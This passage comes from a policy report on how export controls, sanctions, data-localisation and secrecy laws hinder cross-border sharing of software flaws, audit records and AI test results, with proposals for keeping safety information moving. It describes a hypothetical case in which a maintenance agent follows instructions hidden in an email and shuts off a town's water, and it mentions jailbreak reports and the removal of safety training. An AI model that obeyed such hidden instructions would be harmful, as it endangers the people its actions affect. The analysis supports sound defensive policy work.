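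A hacking contest in Japan provides better evidence. At Mobile Pwn2Own, researchers demonstrate flaws in phones, and the sponsor buys the details and immediately passes them to the manufacturers. The American company HP sponsored Pwn2Own in Canada in spring 2015 but pulled out of that November's event in Japan. An HP manager told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to get licences fast enough for the contest, and called the withdrawal "a business and legal risk decision". HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice. The contest's organiser endorsed that figure, but HP wouldn't confirm it.

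HP still planned to take part in Canada the next spring. Canada and Japan had signed the same agreement, but Canada's version of the control was clearer and so easier for a lawyer to apply. The contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016, more than a year before the exemptions. The Zero Day Initiative, formerly part of HP and by then owned by the Japanese company Trend Micro, awarded $215,000 there, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). A sponsor could evidently run the event under the old international text, though having a Japanese parent company may have made the licensing easier.

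### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It cited possible breaches of US sanctions law, according to the law firm Willkie (2019). US officials also said that Huawei's equipment helped the Chinese government spy, which Huawei denies.

A temporary licence with a safety exemption took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products if this was part of research needed to keep existing networks reliable. It also allowed repairs to those networks, updates for existing phones and work on 5G standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) explains that the aim was to protect customers who already relied on Huawei, such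 as rural American broadband companies, while they made other arrangements.

In August the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence but made it harder to use. Anyone relying on it first had to get a signed statement from Huawei that the information or goods would serve a permitted purpose. A researcher who had found a flaw in a Huawei router might therefore have needed this statement before sharing the details.

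The following month the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Huawei from its network of 492 teams in 92 countries, which shared warnings about cyberattacks. Huawei could no longer join the forum's specialist discussions of threats or use its automated system for sharing information about malware, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST said it regretted the decision, which it made to comply with the changing export rules. It was unclear whether the information its members shared counted as a restricted export, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019).

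The safety exemption didn't solve this problem because it covered only flaws in Huawei's own products, while FIRST's members also discuss malware and flaws in other companies' products. There is a security argument for this limit, because an unfixed flaw in an American company's router can be used to break into it, and the US government suspected Huawei of helping Chinese spies. But customers in many countries depended on Huawei to repair their equipment, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the suspension could make those repairs harder.

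FIRST called the suspension temporary and promised to work with Huawei and the US government on a solution. It is unclear when, or whether, Huawei returned. The same week that FIRST suspended Huawei, ONVIF, which sets standards for security cameras, also suspended the company for as long as the US restrictions lasted, according to Security Today's *ONVIF Suspends Huawei* (2019).

When the temporary licence expired in August 2020, the government kept only the permission for security flaws and made it permanent, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* announced. The permanent version still covers only flaws in what Huawei and its affiliates own, possess or control, according to the wording quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

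### The IEEE's eleven days

IEEE, a professional body for engineers based in New York, publishes many of the leading journals in electronics and computing. Six days after the listing, IEEE (2019) told its members that Huawei's staff could not see other people's papers until a journal had accepted them. This excluded them from normal peer review, in which experts read a paper before the journal decides whether to publish it. The guidance was cautious enough to rule out shipping Huawei an IEEE coffee mug, but it still let Huawei's staff submit their own papers and attend public conferences.

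IEEE members objected, and the China Computer Federation announced that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE asked the US government what the rules required and learned that they didn't apply to its publishing. On 2 June IEEE replaced the guidance and let Huawei's employees review papers again.

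The law hadn't changed in those 11 days. IEEE's president, José Moura, explained in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019) that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk. Android Authority (2019) reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance also dropped Huawei in May 2019 and soon readmitted it.

IEEE kept one of its limits, which let Huawei's employees join technical discussions on its mailing lists only if the lists were open or had a public archive. Private technical discussions remained risky because a private email doesn't count as published.

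### The exemption for standards bodies

Standards bodies took longer to get a clear answer. Their members agree on technical rules so that, for example, a phone from one company works on another's network. The temporary licence of May 2019 explicitly allowed 5G standards work with Huawei, but the government dropped that clause in August because it thought the existing exemption for published information was enough. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work, had taken much the same view in June, according to its *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019).

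This left a problem for discussions that weren't public. The notice that removed the clause also warned that giving Huawei controlled technology without a licence remained illegal, so an engineer at a closed meeting had to judge whether each technical answer would disclose controlled technology. If American engineers stayed silent, Huawei's could still speak, so the restriction could reduce American influence over standards that American companies would later have to follow.

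On 18 June 2020, 13 months after the listing, a new US Commerce Department rule let companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. Technology and telecoms companies had asked for the rule, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). The department later extended the permission to other companies on the Entity List.

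The 2020 rule let engineers develop standards with Huawei, but it left some doubt about whether they could also work together on testing. That August, ANSI (2020) asked the government to confirm that the rule also covered certification and conformance testing, which check whether a product meets a standard.

### Why organisations hold back more than the law requires

Over-compliance means giving up lawful activity to avoid any risk of breaking a rule. The table lists it separately from what the law restricted in these episodes.

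| Episode | What the law restricted | What people did beyond that | Time to repair | Who obtained the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade encryption | Exports of strong encryption | Kept the weak option after the limit ended | About 15 years after browsers moved on | Academic researchers and browser makers |
| Intrusion software | Unlicensed exports of certain tools and technology | HP left a contest it might have been able to run | 4 years | US negotiators, after pressure from industry and researchers |
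| Huawei and FIRST | Confidential technology outside the safety exemption | FIRST suspended all of Huawei's access | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei and IEEE journals | Nothing in peer review | IEEE kept Huawei's staff from reviewing | 11 days | IEEE, after its members objected |
| Huawei and standards bodies | Confidential technology, with a three-month exemption for 5G | Some bodies suspended Huawei altogether | 13 months | Technology and telecoms companies |

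Encryption differs from the other cases because software makers kept the weak option out of habit and for compatibility, not from fear of the law. IEEE is the clearest case of over-compliance, since the government confirmed that the rules had never covered its peer review. FIRST is harder to judge because some of what its members shared may have been controlled technology, so its lawyers could have been right about part of the risk.

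A careful organisation might hold back a report even if it is probably allowed to share it. Suppose sharing the report would earn the organisation $10,000 worth of goodwill, and breaking the export rules would cost it $1 million. The organisation would then lose on average by sharing if it thinks the chance of breaking the rules is above 1%. If its lawyers put that chance at 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000 and they will advise against sharing. The report might save other people $5 million, but none of that goes to the organisation.

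If official guidance lowers the lawyers' estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the expected penalty falls to $5,000 and the organisation sends the report. Clearer guidance can therefore lead organisations to share information without a change in the law, as it did at IEEE. A vague exemption may achieve little, because the lawyers still have to guess whether it covers a given report.

### How far the parallel holds for AI test results

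A jailbreak report is much like a report of a software flaw. Both may contain a working attack, and both are most useful if they reach the developer before anyone else, so the exemption for published information suits neither. An AI tester who wants to warn a foreign developer today has reason to share the fear that security researchers had in 2015.

The Huawei case suggests that a listed company can send warnings to the United States more easily than it can receive them from there. The bureau stated in its August 2019 notice that the Entity List doesn't restrict imports, even from listed companies. Z.ai can therefore send its test results to an American laboratory without breaching the Entity List rules. The laboratory has to take more care with its reply if it includes unpublished technology, and Huawei's exemption for security flaws doesn't extend to Z.ai.

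ANSI's question about testing could also come up for AI. An American laboratory and a listed Chinese developer might lawfully help write a standard for measuring whether models assist cyberattacks, but they would still have to ask whether they could exchange unpublished results from using it.

The comparison with security research is weaker for a model's dangerous abilities. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, and the details can then be published, which removes the export problem. If a test shows that an open-weight model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and it may never be safe to publish the details. Governments therefore have a stronger case for restricting those test results than for restricting a report of a router flaw.

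An exemption for information also wouldn't give a tester access to a model, which is what AISI lacked before the launch of Mythos 5.1.

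## Data-localisation and secrecy rules in flaw reporting and auditing

Export controls restrict what leaves a country because it might help a rival, but two other kinds of rule can block safety information even when it has no military use. Data-localisation rules make companies keep certain data inside the country, and secrecy rules bar them from showing records to foreign authorities. China has applied such rules to software flaws and company audits. The Chinese state now learns of many software flaws before a fix exists. In auditing, however, a US threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges led China to give US inspectors access to files it had withheld for more than a decade.

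### China's 2021 rule on software flaws

Three Chinese authorities issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out its duties. If a researcher in Shanghai finds a flaw in a router, the report should travel like this:

1. The researcher may tell the manufacturer, even a foreign one, but may not give unpublished details to anyone else abroad.
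2. The manufacturer must check the flaw at once and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
3. The ministry shares the report with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks.
4. The manufacturer fixes the flaw and warns its customers.
5. The researcher may then publish the flaw together with the remedy, but not tools meant for attacking people with it.

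A researcher who wants to publish a flaw before a fix is available must first assess the risk with the manufacturer and report to both ministries. A manufacturer that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

The two-day deadline binds companies. The rule only encourages other people to report what they find to the state, but if they tell a manufacturer covered by the rule, the state will normally hear of it anyway. It is less clear which manufacturers the rule covers. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the duty as covering any company that does business in China, while Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, found its application to multinational companies ambiguous. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda, still lists the rule among China's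 main cybersecurity rules.

The rule therefore still allows the most useful kind of report abroad, in which the finder tells the company that can fix the flaw. It bars the finder from telling governments, other affected companies or fellow researchers abroad.

### The Log4j case

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do. By one estimate, it was running on a tenth of the world's digital systems in late 2021. On 24 November Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed Log4j's maintainers at the US-based Apache Software Foundation about a flaw that let attackers take control of a machine remotely. By 9 December Chen had also warned them that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

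Later that month the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in sharing information on cyber threats. The suspension was for six months, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Data Center Dynamics reported that the ministry had learned of the flaw from a third party. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, adds that Alibaba was fined, but the other accounts mention only the suspension.

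The rule allowed Chen to report the flaw to Apache, as the product's maker. Alibaba's offence was failing to tell the ministry promptly as well. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rule or on a clause in its partnership contract with Alibaba, but an anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the contract was more likely.

Losing a partnership for six months is a small penalty for a company of Alibaba's size, but the case was widely reported. According to Duo, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j, feared the case would deter Chinese researchers from reporting flaws responsibly.

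### What happened to reports from China

Software companies usually credit the people who report flaws to them, so researchers can count Chinese reports before and after the rule. Scott and colleagues did this for Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. They looked for changes at three dates: July 2020, when a draft of the Data Security Law first suggested a reporting duty; July 2021, when the authorities published the rule; and September 2021, when it took effect.

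Only Microsoft's figures changed sharply at any of these dates. Reports credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level, 61% below a statistical forecast. But almost all of the fall came from one company, Qihoo 360, which had supplied 691 of the 1,090 Chinese reports before July 2020 and supplied 11 afterwards. The US Commerce Department had added Qihoo to the Entity List on 5 June 2020. Scott and colleagues concluded that this listing, not the Chinese rule, was the main cause of the fall.

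If they are right, an American restriction reduced flaw reports to Microsoft more than a Chinese secrecy rule did. The Entity List doesn't forbid a listed firm to send information to the United States, so this may be another case of people holding back more than the law requires. Some of the reports may also have continued without credit, since uncredited reports to Microsoft rose by about as much as Chinese ones fell, though only for around five months.

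Another, simpler explanation is that one researcher changed jobs. Yuki Chen, who had written nearly 70% of the reports from Qihoo's most productive Microsoft team, left in 2020 to help found a company called Cyber Kunlun. By Benincasa's count, Cyber Kunlun supplied over 40% of Chinese reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, and Chen wrote most of those. Chen accounted for so many of the country's reports that this move could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

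Benincasa's longer study for ETH Zurich, *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024), found no general decline. The table lists its monthly averages alongside the other counts.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reports to Microsoft (Scott and colleagues) | 59 in June 2020 | About 11 a month from July 2020 | The fall came 14 months before the rule took effect |
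| Chinese reports to Microsoft (*China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem*) | 18 a month, 2017–2020 | 22 a month, 2021–2023 | The later period includes eight months before the rule |
| Chinese reports to Apple (same study) | 6 a month, 2017–2020 | 11 a month, 2021 to January 2022 | Only five of the later months fall under the rule |
| Chinese reports to Google's Android (same study) | 19 a month throughout 2017–2023 | No lasting change | An average can hide short dips |
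| Industrial-control flaws published in a Chinese state database (Cary and Del Rosso) | A few hundred a year, 2018–2020 | 10 in 2022 | Counts publication, not reports to manufacturers |

The two Microsoft counts differ partly because they cover different periods. Scott and colleagues also assigned countries only to organisations, so they would have missed Chinese researchers whom Microsoft credited by name alone.

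The last row of the table is the best evidence that the rule reduced what others could learn. Industrial control systems run factories and power stations, and Chinese researchers had been publishing hundreds of flaws in them. Cary and Del Rosso think the likely cause of the drop is that the database was waiting for fixes before publishing. But if the ministry had passed the reports on to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once the fixes came out. They didn't, which suggests that manufacturers weren't getting the reports. Cary and Del Rosso also learned that one foreign manufacturer, which was reporting its own flaws to the ministry, was receiving far fewer reports from China and none from the ministry. That is a single company's experience, and they don't name the company.

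Information about flaws also comes out of China. In *Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards found about 1,400 flaws that appeared in Chinese public databases first, often several months before they were public elsewhere.

In 2018, China had already stopped its researchers from competing in hacking contests abroad, a year after Chinese teams won nearly 80% of the prize money at one of them, Pwn2Own. Nobody at Pwn2Own tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel phone in 2022 or 2023. Losing the Chinese teams probably hurt manufacturers more than any effect of the 2021 rule visible in the counts, because those teams had specialised in the hardest targets.

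*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines whether China became even more secretive about flaws after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected American companies in April 2026. If it had, Mosk reasoned, Chinese companies would publish fewer of their own flaws, outside bodies would publish a larger share, and fewer independent researchers would study Chinese products, but none of these changes occurred.

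Mosk's main result concerns a restriction by Anthropic, which doesn't serve Chinese companies. Huawei and Lenovo therefore couldn't use the model to search their own code. The companies that could use it more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian companies, and fixed them as quickly as before. The size of the gap is uncertain because Anthropic chose large firms that were already good at security, and Chinese firms disclose under different rules. But some flaws in products used in many countries probably remain unfound because the manufacturers had to rely on weaker tools.

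### The case for telling the state early

A government has good reasons to want early warning of flaws. It is responsible for hospitals, power stations and its own networks, and in the Log4j case the ministry learned second-hand about a flaw a Chinese company had discovered. Cary and Del Rosso, who are critical of the rule, accept that it could help defenders. If the ministry passes reports to security companies, those companies can write software that detects attacks before the manufacturer has a fix. American security companies, by contrast, often learn of a flaw only when it becomes public or someone attacks a customer.

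The benefit depends on who else sees the reports. CNCERT/CC's partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. An unfixed flaw is as useful to the ministry's hackers as to the country's defenders. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) and considered the rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that the feared stockpiling was probably happening, but Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data was too little to establish a trend.

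Foreign companies have responded by telling Chinese firms less. Microsoft gives security companies advance notice of its monthly fixes so they can prepare defences. In July 2025 it cut back Chinese companies' access after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Under Microsoft's current terms, companies in countries that require flaws to be reported to the state get general information six hours ahead and no code that demonstrates the flaw, which leaves Chinese defenders less time to prepare. Trusted companies elsewhere can get five days.

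Democracies have adopted a version of the same duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities of a flaw that attackers are exploiting. When the Act was still a proposal, experts from more than 50 organisations objected that dozens of agencies would share a list of unfixed flaws, and that the list would attract spies.

The AI Act's incident reports raise a similar problem. A report that includes a working jailbreak or a model's instructions for making a pathogen would interest an intelligence service, and the AI Office will hold many such reports if developers comply. Unlike the Chinese rule, however, EU law doesn't stop a developer from warning foreign governments or other companies at the same time. An AI authority that wants foreign developers to report promptly would also do well to keep the reports away from agencies that attack other countries'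 systems.

### Audit papers that inspectors couldn't see

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors who check the accounts of every company listed in the United States, including foreign companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors examined and why they accepted a company's figures.

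China refused to let US inspectors review audits of Chinese companies. Its rules treated audit working papers as possible state secrets, required auditors to keep them in mainland China and left inspections there mainly to Chinese officials. A securities law in force since 2020 also forbids anyone to send securities records abroad without official consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law sets a similar rule for requests from foreign enforcement bodies. In 2013, US and Chinese regulators agreed to share some working papers for investigations of suspected wrongdoing, but not for routine inspections.

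American investors could still buy the shares. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges and brokers to stop trading a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

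In December 2021 the board formally found that it couldn't inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put more than 200 companies at risk of a trading ban in 2024. Congress was already considering a shorter deadline. In April 2022 Chinese regulators proposed dropping the requirement that their own officials carry out most of the inspection work, and on 26 August the two countries signed an agreement.

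It let the board's inspectors do three things that China had resisted: choose any audit firm and any audit to inspect, see complete working papers without deletions, and question the staff who did the work. China kept some control over the process. Its officials helped arrange the interviews and passed on documents, and inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data.

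More than 30 inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December 2022, the board announced that it had received full access, and it withdrew its finding.

### What the inspections found

The board published the first results in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it examined by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of the four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In each of these seven cases, the auditor had signed off the accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts themselves were not necessarily wrong. The board called the results unacceptable but said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar ones. Inspectors tend to pick the riskiest audits, so the rate of seven in eight can't be applied to Chinese audits in general.

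Access also allowed the board to punish firms. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

The pressure continued after the agreement. Congress shortened the period from three years to two in December 2022, and the Act has no expiry date. If China obstructs inspections again, the board can make a new finding and start a new two-year period.

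### Why the threat worked, and what an AI regulator has

The board had wanted these papers for more than a decade. The penalty for withholding them changed in 2020, so the Act very probably deserves much of the credit for the concession. It also helped that the Luckin fraud had embarrassed Chinese regulators and that by 2022 Beijing wanted to calm investors during a weak year for the economy. The concession came before any company lost its listing under the Act, as Drezner's theory would predict.

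The table compares this threat with two measures against AI developers.

| What made the threat work | Audit inspections | EU AI Office and a Chinese developer | US ban on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valued market | American investors' money | Paying customers in the EU | Federal agencies, which probably brought in little revenue |
| A dated deadline | Three years without inspection, later two | Days for incident reports under the Code of Practice; the Office can set dates for other requests | Dates for agencies to remove the software, none for DeepSeek |
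| A precise demand | Complete papers, free choice of audits and interviews | Named documents, or access to the model for evaluation | None stated |
| A way to comply | China could relax its own rules | The developer can hand over what it holds, but may need Chinese approval | None known |

The AI Office comes closer to having all four than any other AI regulator in this comparison. Its weakest point is its control over market access, because Europeans can keep using an open-weight model after its developer has left. By contrast, a company can't sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange once the exchange delists it. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe has much less to lose than Alibaba had in New York.

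Complying is harder than it looks, because the threat fell on companies but only their government could meet the demand. Beijing conceded for more than 200 companies, including some of China's largest, but it might not for one AI developer facing a €15 million fine. It would have more reason to negotiate if several large European countries acted together, or if the threat covered every Chinese developer.

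The Act also required only that inspectors have access, whatever they found. KPMG's Chinese firm failed on all four audits, but its clients kept their listings because the inspectors had been able to examine the work. An AI regulator could set a similar requirement, since there is no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough, but it is easy to tell whether a developer has let an evaluator run the tests. The option to view sensitive records without copying them might suit training data or the details of a dangerous experiment.

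Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would instead leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were among the companies whose papers China was most likely to regard as secret. A regulator that demands access to AI developers' records may likewise lose the developers it most wants to inspect while keeping those with ordinary records.

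The audit agreement was also slow, signed twenty months after the Act. An official who needs an incident log within two days could not wait that long, so such an agreement is useful in an emergency only if it exists before the incident.

### Data-localisation laws and incident response

Governments often defend localisation as a security measure, since data kept at home is harder for a foreign state to demand. But security teams detect attacks by comparing records from many places. If the same attacker targets a bank's offices in Mumbai, Frankfurt and São Paulo, the pattern may be visible only to someone who can see all three sets of logs. A bank that must keep those logs separate needs a team in each country, and may be unable to use a foreign specialist who has seen the attack before.

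The legal scholars Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo examined which measures in ISO 27002, a widely used international standard for information security, depend on moving data across borders. They concluded that strict localisation would hamper 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls. They analysed how security work is organised and did not measure how many more attacks succeed under localisation. A before-and-after study would be difficult because companies rarely publish their breaches, and countries that adopt localisation often change other security rules at the same time.

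Ukrainian law required government data to be stored on servers inside the country until parliament relaxed the rule a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. Officials then moved important records to data centres abroad. Russian missiles hit a government data centre soon afterwards.

Data-localisation laws barely affect incident response if they require a company to keep a copy of its data at home but let it send another abroad. If they forbid sending the data abroad, or require approval each time, they can delay the response for as long as officials take to decide. For AI developers, the records most likely to be held up are conversations that show how a user got a model to do something dangerous. They contain personal data, so these laws are more likely to cover them than a test score. Investigators in another country can seldom work out the cause without these conversations.

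## Proposals for keeping safety information moving across restrictions

Several proposals would let test results and incident reports cross borders even when governments restrict the model. Most have no track record in AI, so the case for them is based on precedents from other industries and on expert judgement. Many of the experts work for developers, testing organisations or governments that would gain or lose from the proposals.

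### An incident with evidence in three countries

Suppose a Chinese developer on the US Entity List publishes the weights of a model powerful enough to fall under the EU's incident-reporting rules. A German company hosts the model, and a water company uses that service to run a maintenance agent. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them, shutting off a town's water for a day.

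Three organisations hold part of the evidence:

- The host has the logs of what the agent read and did.
- The developer has unpublished tests in which the model obeyed similar instructions, and knows which change in training would help.
- An American evaluator found an attack of this kind weeks earlier, and knows which versions of the model it works on.

| Sender | Recipient | Position under present rules |
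|---|---|---|
| Host | AI Office | Lawful, but the AI Act doesn't require it |
| Host | Developer | Lawful for technical details, harder for logs that contain personal data |
| Developer | AI Office | Required, but probably needs Chinese approval if the records are in mainland China |
| Developer | US evaluator | Usually lawful |
| US evaluator | Host | Usually lawful |
| US evaluator | Developer | May need a US licence if the report contains unpublished technology |

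European rules cause some of the difficulty. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly over transfers of Europeans' data to China, so the host's lawyers would probably want to remove personal details before sending the logs. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to warn the other hosts running the same weights.

### A standing safety exemption

A safety exemption is a clause in a sanction or export control that lets people share safety information without applying for permission first. A general licence can also allow this, but the issuing agency can change it quickly, as the US Commerce Department did with Huawei's.

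Sanctions law has a recent precedent. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions, and the US Treasury issued matching general licences later that month. Aid agencies had complained that banks and suppliers refused lawful business for fear of penalties, much as lawyers may block a lawful test report.

None of the American or Chinese rules described earlier contains an exemption written for AI safety. The nearest is the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure, which may or may not cover a jailbreak. A clearer clause would have to settle four things:

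- what people may send, such as incident reports, test results and the prompts needed to repeat a test
- who may receive it, including listed developers, hosts and foreign safety institutes
- what stays under control, such as unpublished weights and training methods
- what records the sender must keep, and whether the sender must notify officials afterwards.

With this exemption, the American evaluator could send its attack to the listed developer on the day of the incident. But the developer would still need Chinese approval to answer the AI Office, because the exemption doesn't change Chinese law. The exemption also doesn't require the evaluator to share its findings, so it can withhold them if it fears bad publicity or wants to save them for a paper.

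### Secure access for evaluators

Developers often refuse outside testers because they fear theft or leaks. The think tank RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes matching security measures to the depth of testers' access. The table simplifies this scheme.

| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | A leading risk | A matching safeguard |
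|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documents | Finding and spreading jailbreaks | An agreed procedure for disclosing flaws |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, fuller documents and the ability to retrain the model on new examples | Removing its safety training | Retraining only in an isolated environment |
| White-box | Weights, training data, internal test results and design documents | Theft of the weights | Machines from which nobody can export files |

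The framework draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. The 39 participants were experts from AI developers, testing organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google supported the project. Developers want to protect their secrets and evaluators want more access, so if both accept a particular safeguard, that is some evidence in its favour. Their agreement that outside testing should grow is weaker evidence, because it would bring evaluators more work and developers more credibility.

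The experts' views also helped set the risk ratings, along with published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. This is plausible because someone with that permission can remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. The ratings don't estimate how often evaluators leak anything.

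The framework covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators. In the water company's case, the evaluator can already download the weights, so it lacks only the developer's internal tests. After checking Chinese export and data rules, the developer could let the evaluator read those tests on a locked-down machine without copying them.

Two of the suggested contract terms could cause trouble after an incident. One requires evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, which a US evaluator might not lawfully do for a listed firm. The other requires evaluators to destroy data, so an evaluator might have deleted the record of its attack by the time someone needs it. Staff screening, another safeguard in the framework, could also become a test of nationality.

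Even when evaluators have good access, others may not learn the results. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a British parliamentary hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complains that Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

### Access guarantees between governments

One government could promise another that it won't stop developers from giving their models to a named institute before launch. A useful guarantee would set a minimum testing period, perhaps ten working days, and require written reasons for any refusal. With such a guarantee, AISI would at least have known whether the White House or Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from it.

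Softer agreements haven't been enough. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop tests together, but it didn't prevent the White House's request in September 2026. Governments would probably insist on a national security exception in any stronger agreement. The guarantee would then make refusals slower and more visible without ruling them out. It also wouldn't oblige a developer to hand over a model unless domestic law did.

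A guarantee about unreleased models would do little for the water company, because the weights are already public, so the guarantee would have to cover incident records too. China could promise the EU that its developers may release certain logs and test results within two days. Beijing accepted something similar in the US-China audit agreement, but only after a long negotiation in which it had much more to lose.

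### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts another country's test instead of repeating it. About 30 countries, not including China, do this for the security of computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, and most certificates count abroad only up to a limited depth of testing.

AI testing is less settled. Hurel and colleagues say there is no shared standard even for how much access an evaluator needs. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that AISI has also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Governments could more safely start by recognising that a test was competently run than by agreeing on a pass mark. Each could then decide whether the result was good enough.

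Recognition might have prevented the water company's incident if the evaluator had filed its finding as part of a recognised test and the host had read it. But a certificate usually gives only a conclusion, and investigators need the attack itself. The certificate also wouldn't cover the host's own filters or any changes it made to the model. If a laboratory in one country wrongly passed a model, authorities elsewhere that recognised the result would skip a second test that might have caught the error.

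### A neutral body for incident reports

A neutral body would collect reports from companies and researchers in any country, combine them and send out warnings. It would have no power to fine or ban anyone. In the United States, NASA runs a similar scheme for aviation. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties if a pilot reports an unintentional breach within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so the scheme is a better model for reporting near misses than for reporting serious harm, such as a town losing its water supply.

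For serious events, the closer precedent is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which countries agreed within months of the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could spread harmful radiation across borders, the convention requires the state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected. This duty applies to governments, but an AI body would also need reports from companies.

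Article 36 of China's Data Security Law probably wouldn't apply to the body, because the body would have no enforcement powers. The Chinese developer could therefore send its internal tests there more easily than to the AI Office, though rules on personal and important data would still apply. If the body routinely passed files on to regulators, Chinese officials might treat it as a way around the law.

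In the water company's case, the neutral body could be the first to see the host's logs, the developer's tests and the evaluator's attack together. It could warn every known host without naming the water company. But it might not be able to forward the attack to the developer, because US export controls also cover technology that someone abroad passes on, so this design works much better with a safety exemption. The body would also miss people who run the weights privately, since nobody has a list of them.

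### Restrictions with published conditions

A ban could state the fault, the test that would show the developer had fixed it, who would run the test and how soon officials must then decide. It could also expire unless the government renewed it with new reasons. These terms are meant to give the developer a reason to keep sharing information after losing the market.

The EU already has most of the powers it needs. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can first discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. After the water company's incident, the Commission could ask the developer for its internal tests and a version of the model that resists the attack, and appoint an independent laboratory to check the new version.

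The developer may decide the European market isn't worth the effort, or China may refuse permission to send the tests. A new version also doesn't fix the copies people already have, so the Commission would need to set conditions for hosts too, such as replacing the old weights by a set date. If the government's real objection is to the developer's nationality, a duty to publish conditions would at least make that clear, because the government could not name a fault.

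### The US-China incident channel

TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed a system for such warnings shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", its term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day, and both governments expected another exchange in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

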